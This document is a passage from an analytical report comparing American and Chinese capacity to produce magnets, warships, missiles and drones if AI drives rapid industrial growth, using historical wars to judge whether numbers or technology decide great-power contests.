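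The shortages of dysprosium and terbium will probably be the last to end. The Serra Verde mine in Brazil, whose ore is rich in both, plans to expand from 5,000 to 6,500 tonnes of total rare-earth oxide by the end of 2027, but only a small part of that is dysprosium and terbium. A magnet plant without either metal could still make magnets for motors that run at lower temperatures.

China's share of refining has fallen only modestly so far, from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. The IEA projects that it will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Some will probably be late, since equipment made outside China can take years to arrive.

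### What a delay would cost

Suppose a full cutoff would hold back American robot production for two or three years, which is optimistic if the cutoff began before the new plants opened. If a country that normally grows 2.5% a year stopped growing for that long, it would end up only 5% to 7% smaller than it would have been. An automated economy growing at a continuously compounded rate of 0.59 a year would more than triple in two years and grow almost sixfold in three.

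A shortage of magnets would not stop all growth. Existing robots would keep working, and engineers could use heavier motors in machines that stay in one place, saving the best magnets for robot arms. But even if the shortage only halved America's growth rate for two years, America would lose the equivalent of a year of growth, which is longer than its current lead in AI.

Stockpiles are the cheapest protection against a cutoff. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of vulnerable imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. The magnets the United States imports from China each year would fit in a cube about ten meters on a side. But the stockpile would have to grow with the economy. If demand doubled every year, a year's supply at today's rate would last about nine months. If a cutoff came after three years of that growth and no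 one had added to the stockpile, it would last about six weeks.

An automated economy could also build refineries faster than people do today. The chemistry is well known, and AI could help with the adjustments a new plant needs. But robots would do much of the building, and a country short of magnets would have fewer robots.

China would also have to consider retaliation. The United States and its allies can withhold chipmaking machines, but that would slow China's chip production gradually, whereas the 2025 magnet shortage closed car plants within weeks.

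How much leverage China keeps depends on when an industrial explosion begins. If it began in 2027 or 2028, most of the new plants outside China would still be unfinished. By the mid-2030s, America and its allies might make enough magnets to withstand a cutoff of Chinese supplies, partly because China's export restrictions in 2025 led them to start building.

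## How far the United States and China differ in capacity to produce weapons

China builds many more ships than the United States and could probably make many more drones, but the US Navy is still more than twice as large as China's by tonnage. American missile factories will need years to replace the missiles US forces fired in a 39-day war with Iran in 2026. The Chinese government keeps secret whether its factories could produce missiles faster.

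Weapons in stock, yearly output and the speed at which output could rise are different quantities, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another. THAAD, for example, is an American interceptor that shoots down ballistic missiles. The United States had an estimated 234 to 278 of them left in July 2026, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges* (2026). The manufacturer makes 96 a year and plans to reach 400. Only the stock would matter in a month-long war, but it would soon matter very little in an industrial explosion. If output started at 96 a year and doubled annually, three years of production would total 672 interceptors, well over twice the present stock.

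### Where the figure of 232 comes from

American politicians often say that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. The number comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated online in 2023, as Trevithick reported in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (2023). The slide puts Chinese capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and American capacity at less than 100,000. Gross tonnage measures the space inside a ship, and the Navy took its figures from commercial data, so the slide mostly compares tankers, bulk carriers and container ships. A Navy spokesperson said it was meant to show context and trends.

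The ratio of Chinese to American merchant shipbuilding is a poor guide to how many warships each country can build. American yards built 0.11% of the world's merchant tonnage in 2024 and effectively none in 2025, while China's share rose above 53%, according to Funaiole's testimony to Congress, *Charting a New Course*. Yet the US Navy took delivery of two destroyers, two nuclear submarines and two smaller warships in 2025.

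A merchant ship is also far simpler than a warship of similar size. *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025) cites unofficial estimates that China's third aircraft carrier cost $6 billion to $8 billion. That is about 50 times the price of a new supertanker.

### The two navies

The table's naval figures come from a private tracker of the world's fleets, which Hill republished in *Top Ten Navies by Aggregate Displacement, 1 January 2026* (2026). The American tonnage is calculated from the tracker's growth figures.

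| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Naval tonnage at the start of 2026 | about 7.4 million | just over 3 million |
| Surface warships that entered service in 2025 | 1 | 14 |
| Share of world merchant shipbuilding in 2025 | almost none | 53% |

China's 14 ships included an aircraft carrier, an amphibious assault ship and seven destroyers. The American figure understates how many ships were delivered in 2025, because most of them were due to enter service in 2026. But 2025 was the first year since 2015 in which the US Navy commissioned no destroyers.

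China's fleet grew by about 200,000 tons in 2025. At that pace, it would need about 20 years to match the American fleet's tonnage if the American fleet stayed the same size. From 2022 to 2026, the American fleet gained slightly more tonnage than the Chinese one, though much of its latest growth came from supply ships and from a ship that the tracker had previously missed.

China's navy has more ships than the US Navy. The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025) counts over 370 Chinese ships and 296 American ones, but warns that ship counts and tonnage are a poor way to compare what two navies can do. China would not need to match the whole US Navy to win near its own coast, since American ships are spread around the world.

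The number of missile launch cells, the tubes in a warship's deck that hold its missiles, is a better measure of a navy's firepower than its number of ships. In 2004 the US Navy had more than 200 times as many cells as China's navy. By 2023 it had about twice as many, and analysts think China could pass it by 2027, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy faces growing shipbuilding and fleet expansion challenge*.

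The Chinese ships are also newer. About 70% of them were launched after 2010, compared with 25% of American ones, according to CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*. US naval intelligence considers the Chinese ships' design and materials comparable in many cases to those of American ships. China's navy is weaker at hunting submarines and at resupplying ships far from home, and it has no recent combat experience.

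### Missiles and interceptors

The United States' most severe shortage is of missiles, without which launch cells are useless. The table shows three types that it used heavily against Iran. Most of the figures come from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The number of Patriots fired comes from Small Wars Journal, and the THAAD range comes from an earlier CSIS estimate reported by Responsible Statecraft.

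| Missile | Fired in the war | Recent yearly output | Planned yearly capacity | Stock back to its prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk (hits targets on land) | over 1,000 | under 200 | over 1,000 | late 2030 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE (interceptor) | 1,060–1,430 | 650 | 2,000 | after mid-2029 |
| THAAD (interceptor) | 190–290 | 96 | 400 | end of 2029 |

The United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). That is about 340 a week, while the factory was making 12 or 13. American forces receive only half of the 650 Patriots made each year, so replacing the missiles they used would take three to four and a half years. If production rose to 2,000 a year with the same split, it would take 13 to 17 months.

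The Pentagon has begun to pay for higher production rates for missile interceptors. In August 2026 it announced agreements to triple Patriot production and quadruple THAAD production (Oliverio, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*, 2026). These are capacity goals, and factories will meet them only if Congress keeps funding orders and suppliers keep up.

The shortage was foreseeable. CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, published in January 2023, concluded from war games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan that the United States would probably run out of some weapons, such as long-range precision-guided missiles, in less than a week. It could keep fighting with its many shorter-range weapons, but its aircraft and ships would have to come closer to use them and would be easier to shoot down or sink. The games assumed the stocks of that time, before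 the war with Iran.

### How little is known about China's output

China publishes no comparable figures for missiles. The Star's *Why US Himars missile shortfalls raise stakes for a potential Taiwan Strait* (2026) says China's defense industry appears to be working "at an elevated tempo", a phrase that could mean a rise of 10% or a doubling. The American shortage therefore doesn't show that China has plenty of missiles. No recent war has emptied China's stocks, but China may also lack enough missiles for a long one.

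Military spending and arms revenue are not good measures of production capacity either. China's military spending rose 32% in real terms over five years, yet revenue fell at four of its seven big state arms companies, according to an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies described in Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026). The reported causes were purges of managers and pressure from the army for lower prices. Purges might reduce output, but lower prices would let the army buy more with the same money. The aircraft maker AVIC had arms revenue of $32.2 billion in 2025, less than half of Lockheed Martin's $72.1 billion, but price differences could account for some of that gap.

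Ships are easier to count because they are visible in satellite images, but estimates of how much Chinese shipbuilding is military still conflict. According to the US Navy's slide, warships bring in over 70% of Chinese shipbuilding revenue. Funaiole and colleagues found that China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), which builds most of the Chinese navy's ships, got only 23% of its revenue from defense in 2023. The second figure is more believable because CSSC is also the world's largest builder of merchant ships.

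Submarines are even harder to count, and the fleet tracker's compiler no longer trusts that his figure for one Chinese class is accurate to within two boats. China also keeps its plans for the fleet secret, so forecasts of 425 or 435 ships by 2030 are American estimates.

### Why missile production rises slowly

A missile can take more than four years to arrive after Congress pays for it. For the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, CSIS expects the Pentagon to take six months to sign the 2027 contract. The first missile should arrive 36 months later, and the last of that year's order 11 months after that. The 36 months include time spent making parts and time spent waiting while the factory finishes other orders.

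In Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), Mark Cancian of CSIS says some missiles take much longer to replace than others mainly because the United States ordered fewer of them in the past. US forces fired over 1,100 JASSMs and about as many Tomahawks at Iran, but the JASSM stock should recover within about a year. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, while Tomahawk purchases averaged 86 a year.

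Companies seldom keep spare machines and workers for orders that may never come. CSIS's *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy* adds that the Pentagon has encouraged them to produce at the lowest cost, which removed nearly all their spare capacity.

This pattern affects solid rocket motors most. To make one, workers mix powdered aluminum with a rubbery binder and ammonium perchlorate, which supplies oxygen, then pour the mixture into a casing and leave it to harden. They then inspect the inside, because a hidden crack can make the motor explode. Armies and space programs are almost the only buyers, and the end of the Space Shuttle in 2011 took away a major customer, according to The Washington Times (2025). Contrary Research's *The American Missile Crisis* says that only a handful of American companies are allowed to cast the motors, but that ammonium perchlorate is the tighter limit.

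Other shortages are less specific to missiles. Warheads need explosives and metal casings, which come from specialized plants. Shipyards need welders, and in 2023 the Navy secretary complained that low unemployment made them hard to find. The shortage affects repairs as well as new ships. In November 2022, 18 of the Navy's 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it.

### What AI and robots could speed up

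The easiest gain would come from running existing factories for more hours. The Pentagon's standard production rate assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week, so the machines are idle about three-quarters of the time. The Patriot factory could make 2,000 interceptors a year instead of 650 with its present buildings and tools if it had enough workers and parts. Capable robots could supply the labor almost at once, but the factory would get the extra parts only if its suppliers had robots too.

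Robots would also suit work with explosives, which is dangerous for people, and AI could check X-ray images of rocket motors for cracks. But propellant needs time to harden, and a chemical plant that already runs day and night would need more equipment to produce more. Welding robots are common in car plants, where they repeat the same welds, but a submarine has thousands of different joints in cramped spaces, and welding those would require much more adaptable machines.

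Where only one company makes a part, AI might redesign it so that others could make it too. Engineers would still have to test the new version, sometimes by firing a real missile. AI could do least about irregular orders, because those depend on Congress. Automation might make them less harmful, though, because a robot factory could close for five years without losing its instructions, while today skilled workers leave when orders stop and take their knowledge with them.

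Taiwan's 2027 defense budget would pay for more production of warhead bodies and explosives, using partly and fully automated equipment, according to the Taipei Times' *Military budgets more arms production* (2026). The plan is too recent to have produced results.

### Drones

Small drones avoid many of these bottlenecks. They need no rocket motor and share most of their parts with civilian products. Ukraine, which had hardly any drone industry before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, now makes millions of drones a year.

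*Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap, accurate weapons are the only ones the United States could produce in large enough numbers within two years to help defend Taiwan. It argues that no reform would produce enough submarines, fighter jets and complex missiles in that time.

American drone purchases have grown quickly from a low base. The Biden administration's Replicator program aimed for thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within 18 to 24 months. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (Dilts 2026) reports that the current Drone Dominance program has $1.1 billion to buy about 340,000 drones by the end of 2027. That is still only a fraction of what Ukraine makes in a year. Each drone would cost about $3,200, so a single Patriot interceptor, at $3.9 million, costs as much as 1,200 drones.

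China could probably make far more military drones than the United States, because its companies already dominate the production of commercial drones and the batteries and magnets in them. Chinese factories would have to add military radios, explosives and protection against jamming, but the airframe, motors and cameras would need little change. If China cut off exports of batteries and magnets, American drone production would suffer much sooner than submarine production.

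The small drones that dominate the fighting in Ukraine would be less useful in the Pacific, because most can't fly from China to Taiwan. Either side would need larger drones, or ships and aircraft to carry small ones closer. The Pentagon has also requested more than 27,000 cheap cruise missiles, which fly much farther. Most cruise missiles use small jet engines for the main part of the flight, so they put less strain on the supply of rocket motors. They are probably a better use of an American lead in AI than small drones, because they depend more on guidance and less on cheap Chinese parts.

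### Which civilian factories could switch

Shipyards are China's clearest opportunity to produce more weapons. The China State Shipbuilding Corporation owns 12 yards that build warships and also produce 17% of the country's merchant tonnage. It owns another 23 yards that build mainly merchant ships and produce another 23% of that tonnage. At the largest sites, destroyers and container ships share steel and dry docks. In 2016 part of the company put a large merchant yard in Qingdao under the control of a submarine builder.

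Foreign customers, including the Taiwanese shipping company Evergreen, pay for much of this capacity. They buy over 75% of the merchant tonnage from CSSC's yards. In a war, China could give their dry dock space to its navy.

The yards could quickly start repairing damaged warships and building transports, because that is close to what they do already. Since 2015, China has also required some new civilian ships to meet military standards, so it could use part of its merchant fleet to carry troops and fuel. Building more destroyers would take longer. Funaiole notes that warships and merchant ships are built very differently, and that building both may make a yard less efficient. The yards would also need more radars, missile launchers and engines from other factories. French and German companies sold China hundreds of engines for its frigates and destroyers between 2013 and 2025, and those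 sales would presumably stop.

Car plants would have more trouble switching to military production. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy to Revitalize the Defense Industrial Base for the 21st Century* says an ordinary carmaker could no longer switch to tanks, as Ford did in the Second World War, because the American Abrams tank has depleted-uranium armor and secret technology. That is a good reason not to expect Abrams tanks from a car plant, but one could still make military trucks, drones or simpler armored vehicles. Switching to an unfamiliar military product would probably take longer than the eight to ten months Ford needed to convert its Louisville plant.

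A large civilian industry helps least in building submarines and stealth aircraft. A submarine's hull must survive crushing pressure, its machinery must be almost silent, and many of its parts have no civilian use. China's first Zhou-class submarine sank beside the pier during preparations for sea trials, according to the Pentagon report summarized in Erickson (2025), *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*. One accident is weak evidence about a whole industry, but Doshi and colleagues also think the United States is still ahead under water. Stealth aircraft need special coatings, very precise surfaces and engines of a kind China has struggled to make.

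China's factories would therefore give it the largest advantage in the weapons whose production both countries could expand fastest. An American lead in AI might preserve the US advantage in submarines and aircraft for longer, but if output doubled every year, a country with several times as many drones and missiles might gain a military advantage before it could build better submarines.

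## Whether numbers or technology won past great-power contests

In past wars, the side with greater numbers usually won if the two sides' technology was at most a few years apart, as in the Second World War. A technological lead of a generation or more outweighed numbers. In the First Opium War, for example, Britain easily defeated China, which had about three times Britain's manufacturing output. For AI to create a gap that large, a seven-month lead in AI would have to produce about 20 years of military progress.

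### The Second World War

In *The economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, he argues, Germany and Japan kept beating countries with larger economies because they moved fast, surprised their enemies and had better-led troops. From 1942 the two sides wore each other down, and the larger economies won.

| Year | Allied GDP as a multiple of Axis GDP | Soviet GDP as a multiple of German GDP |
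|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

These figures count only the great powers and treat the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout, although neither was fighting Germany before 1941.

The Allies' lead in weapons was larger than their lead in GDP. From 1942 to 1944 they made at least two and a half times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, three times as many guns, and five times as many tanks and warships. Allied factories mass-produced a few standard models, while German factories relied on skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product. Germany began to switch to mass production only in 1942–43.

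Harrison thinks most German weapons were better than American ones, and that German and Japanese troops would have kept winning against equal numbers. But their advantage in quality was small enough for numbers to overcome, and the British and Americans built up forces three times as large as those they faced. The Soviets had better tanks than the Germans in 1941, but the Germans had better ones by 1943.

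The Soviet Union beat Germany on the eastern front despite having a smaller economy, partly by moving 44% of its national product from civilian to military use in two years and partly with American aid. Germany was also fighting other enemies. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), the historian Phillips O'Brien argues that air and sea power decided the war. He points out that Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States all put at least two-thirds of their weapons production into aircraft, ships and anti-aircraft defenses. Even a famous tank battle destroyed only a small part of a year's output. Allied bombers and submarines did more damage by wrecking factories, cutting off fuel and sinking supply ships.

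O'Brien still focuses on production, but he considers the ability to attack an enemy's factories as important as the number of factories. He probably gives too little weight to soldiers, since most of the Germans killed in combat died fighting the Soviet Union.

America's wartime expansion was slow compared with an industrial explosion. CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* says American GDP grew 72% between 1940 and 1945, and Harrison's figures imply 56%. An economy growing at 0.59 a year would grow that much in nine to 11 months. A smaller country that hoped to win before its rival could expand production would therefore have much less time than Germany and Japan had.

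### The First Opium War

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that China had 29.8% of world manufacturing in 1830 and Britain had 9.5%. China's share was nearly eight times Britain's in 1800, but the two were equal by 1860, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

Britain went to war with China in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Britain never had more than about 20,000 troops there, and the Chinese forces were far larger. But many Chinese soldiers had matchlock muskets, which Europeans had given up more than a century earlier. The British also had steamships, including the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, which could go up shallow rivers against the wind and tow sailing warships. In 1842 the British took the city where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze and cut off much of Beijing's grain supply. China soon made peace,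 giving up Hong Kong and paying 21 million silver dollars.

This is the clearest case of technology beating numbers, but China's manufacturing lead was of little military use. Most of its output was cloth and other handmade goods, and household looms couldn't be used to make steam engines. Britain scored 25 on Bairoch's index of industrial output per person in 1830, while China scored 6 (Macmillan, *National and International Variations*). Britain was also by far the world's largest iron producer, so it probably outproduced China in the industries that mattered most for the war. China today leads in steel, ships and electronics, which makes it a very different opponent.

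The Chinese government was also bad at using the country's resources. It collected little tax for its size, and its generals reported defeats to the emperor as victories. *The War Ledger*, a study of how wars between great powers begin and end, finds that winning depends both on how many resources a country has and on its government's ability to mobilize them.

### Germany in 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks without an advantage in numbers or technology. By Harrison's figures, Britain and France together produced a quarter more than Germany and Austria in 1938, even without their empires. Germany had roughly 2,400 tanks on the western front and its opponents had about 4,000, some with thicker armor and better guns.

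Germany had a better plan and better communications. It sent most of its armored divisions through the Ardennes forest, where the French didn't expect a major attack, while the best Allied units were moving into Belgium. Nearly all German tanks had radios, so commanders could change direction in hours. But the plan could have failed if the French had bombed the columns of vehicles stuck on the forest roads.

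The case matters because AI might improve planning and communication without new factories. A country with much better AI could perhaps win a battle this way with the weapons it already had.

A quick victory can also change the numbers. Germany later extracted 30% to 40% of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. If we count all the territory each side controlled in 1942 at its prewar output, the Allies' lead in GDP was only 1.3 to one. But Germany's better planning in 1940 won a campaign without preventing a long war. Britain stayed in the war, and by 1942 Germany was also fighting the Soviet Union and the United States.

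### The Cold War

The Soviet Union passed the United States in steel production in the 1970s, and by 1988 it made about 163 million tonnes a year to America's 90 million. American intelligence estimated that the Soviets also made two to three times as many tanks. In 1986 the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, compared with about 23,000 for the United States, but it dissolved in 1991.

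The rest of the Soviet economy was much weaker. Total Soviet output was at most about half of America's, and the Soviet Union spent a far larger share of it on its military. By the late 1980s, income levels in Japan and the largest western European countries were 70% to 80% of America's, while the Soviet Union was still far behind.

Soviet commanders also worried about computers. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later reported that Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, complained to him in 1983 that small children in America played with computers while many offices in the Soviet defense ministry had none. Ogarkov also said the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution.

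The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so no one knows whether Soviet numbers would have beaten American technology. The Cold War is better evidence that a country can lead in steel and tanks for more than a decade and still lose the wider contest. It is a poor guide to China, which is much closer to the United States in total output than the Soviet Union was and makes most of the world's consumer electronics.

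### Does military power follow production?

The best-known general theory is in Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1988), which covers five centuries. Kennedy argues that countries grow at different speeds, partly because new technology helps some more than others, and that military power eventually follows economic growth. Rich countries find it easier to pay for weapons in peacetime and to supply armies in war. They decline if they put too much of their output into the military or conquer more than they can afford to hold.

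The United States was by far the largest manufacturer in the world in the 1930s but took little part in the rivalries of Europe. Kennedy says the military balance had "caught up" with the economic one by 1943. The Habsburgs, who ruled Spain and Austria, instead fought so many wars between 1519 and 1659 that their economies could no longer support their armies.

But the theory sets no limit on how long military power takes to catch up, which makes it hard to disprove. A rich country that is weak may just not have caught up yet. Some wars also fit the theory badly. Prussia and its German allies crushed France in 1870–71, although French and German manufacturing were about equal. Kennedy was also wrong to expect Japan to be much more powerful by the early 21st century, since Japanese growth stalled in the 1990s. *Understretch*, a chapter on the limits of economic power, notes that Kennedy warned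 against "crude economic determinism" and listed geography, morale, alliances and individual folly among the other causes.

The delay would matter much more in an industrial explosion. Three years passed between the fall of France, when America began to rearm seriously, and when Kennedy thinks the military balance caught up. If output doubled every year, a country's economy could grow eightfold in that time. A government might then start a war after judging its chances by the weapons that already existed, even though its rival's factories were about to produce far more.

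### Which measures pick the winner

Beckley found that GDP multiplied by GDP per person predicted the winners of wars and lesser disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than GDP alone or the six-part CINC index. Beckley also examined four long rivalries in which the measures ranked the countries differently: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia before 1917, and the United States and the Soviet Union. In each one, the country with more total resources fared worse.

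Beckley's earlier work also found that income per person was a good predictor of military power, with America's defeat in Vietnam the most obvious exception. Once income was held constant, democracy and Western culture no longer explained the differences between countries, and democracy seemed to make them weaker, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010).

The table applies Beckley's formula to the cases above, using Bairoch's manufacturing estimates for the Opium War and Harrison's prewar GDP figures for the others.

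| Contest | Who had more output | Who had more by Beckley's formula | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and China, 1839–42 | China, 3.1 to 1 | Britain, 1.3 to 1 | Britain |
| Japan and China, from 1937 | China, 1.4 to 1 | Japan, 1.6 to 1 | Japan took much of China but could not finish the war |
| Germany against Britain and France, 1940 | Britain and France, 1.3 to 1 | Britain and France, 1.3 to 1 | Germany |
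| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | About equal | Germany, 2.4 to 1 | The Soviet Union, with Allied help |
| Allied and Axis great powers, from 1942 | Allies, 2.1 to 1 | Allies, 2.4 to 1 | Allies |

Beckley's formula does better than total output for the two wars against China and worse on the eastern front. Harrison argues that income per person usually matters because a poor country's economy tended to fall apart when an enemy attacked, as farmers stopped selling food to cities that had nothing to offer in return. Russia collapsed this way in the First World War, and China did after 1937. Britain was small and depended on imported food, but its transport and administration allowed it to ration what it had. The Soviet Union was an exception, partly because its government could force farmers to feed the towns.

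Modern China doesn't have that weakness. It is poorer per person than the United States, but it has good railways, a capable state and far more machines than any country in the table had. So Beckley's results are a good reason to distrust raw size, but a weaker reason to expect an American victory.

### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies a slower contest, over which country gains most from an industrial revolution. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), he argues that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology across its whole economy. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and makes other inventions more valuable. The usual theory is instead that a country pulls ahead by dominating the newest industries and collecting monopoly profits. A general-purpose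 technology takes decades to have its full effect, and to spread it fastest, a country needs many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

Ding compares the two theories in three cases:

- In the first industrial revolution, Britain's cotton industry grew spectacularly, but Ding gives more credit to the spread of iron machinery and to Britain's large supply of skilled mechanics.
- In the second, America and Germany both overtook Britain. Germany was strong in new industries such as chemicals, but America rose highest by spreading the manufacture of interchangeable parts, with the help of its many mechanical engineers.
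- In the third, Japan took the lead in making important electronic products, and many people expected it to overtake America. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and by the 1990s Japan had stopped catching up.

Japan's case contradicts the simplest versions of both main views. Japan was ahead in factories for the new technology but still lost ground. America gained more from using computers throughout its economy than Japan did from making their parts. If AI works the same way, having the best model or the most robot factories would matter less than how many ordinary companies used AI well.

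That sounds like China's plan to put AI into every industry, but Ding has since argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Ding's mechanism might also be weaker for AI than for earlier technologies, because AI, unlike iron machinery, can teach people to use it and may eventually do their work. If so, a shortage of engineers would hold a country back for less time. Ding's cases also concern productivity over several decades, so they provide little evidence about who would win a war in the first few years.

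### Why past contests are a weak guide

There are very few cases. Ding has three, and Beckley's longer list of wars repeatedly involves the same few great powers. Governments also tend to avoid wars they expect to lose, so the wars that did happen are probably ones in which the sides were unusually hard to compare or someone miscalculated.

Alliances make it hard to decide which economies to compare. In 1942 the Soviet economy was 0.7 times the size of Germany's, while the Allied great powers together had 2.1 times the output of the Axis. Either ratio could describe the fighting in Russia, because American trucks and food helped the Soviet army and British bombers kept German guns and aircraft at home. The Allies also pooled their resources much more than the Axis powers did. This supports the view that the larger bloc wins, but only if its members act together.

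Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for the analogy. None of the wars in the table was between nuclear powers, and no two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war. A nuclear-armed country that fell as far behind as China was in 1840 could destroy its enemy's cities before it lost, unless new technology could stop the missiles.

### How large a gap AI would have to open

A simple model gives some idea of how much better a smaller force has to be. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester considered two forces of sizes x and y. Each unit in the first destroys a enemy units a day, and each unit in the second destroys b. If every unit can fire at any enemy, the first force wins when

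a × x² > b × y²

A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so its numbers count twice. A force facing twice its number therefore needs weapons four times as effective, and one facing three times its number needs weapons nine times as effective. If each unit can fight only one enemy at a time, weapons two or three times as effective are enough. Real battles follow neither rule closely, but the rules help explain why slightly better German tanks could not make up for a five-to-one disadvantage in numbers.

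Advantages of four or nine to one usually come from a new generation of weapons. The two-year leads in tank design on the eastern front were too short to produce one, while the gap in the Opium War was more than long enough. Aschenbrenner's example of the Iraqi army in 1991, which was 20 to 30 years behind, suggests that two decades may be enough, though the test is imperfect because Iraq was also fighting a coalition with a vastly larger economy.

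If 20 years is the right figure, a country seven months ahead in AI would need military research to run about 34 times as fast as it does now. A nine-month lead would require research to run about 27 times as fast, and a four-month lead 60 times. Research running 100 times as fast, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, would easily be enough. AI that only doubled or tripled the speed of research would give the leader an advantage of a year or two, about as much as better tanks gave the Germans in 1943.

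The leader in AI would also have to build the new weapons before its rival did. Suppose each weapon needs a new factory, which takes 24 months to build in America and 11 in China. If China got the same AI seven months after America, its factory would open in month 18, six months before the American one. Unless America converted existing plants or built much faster, it could be decades ahead in design and still have the older weapons in the field.
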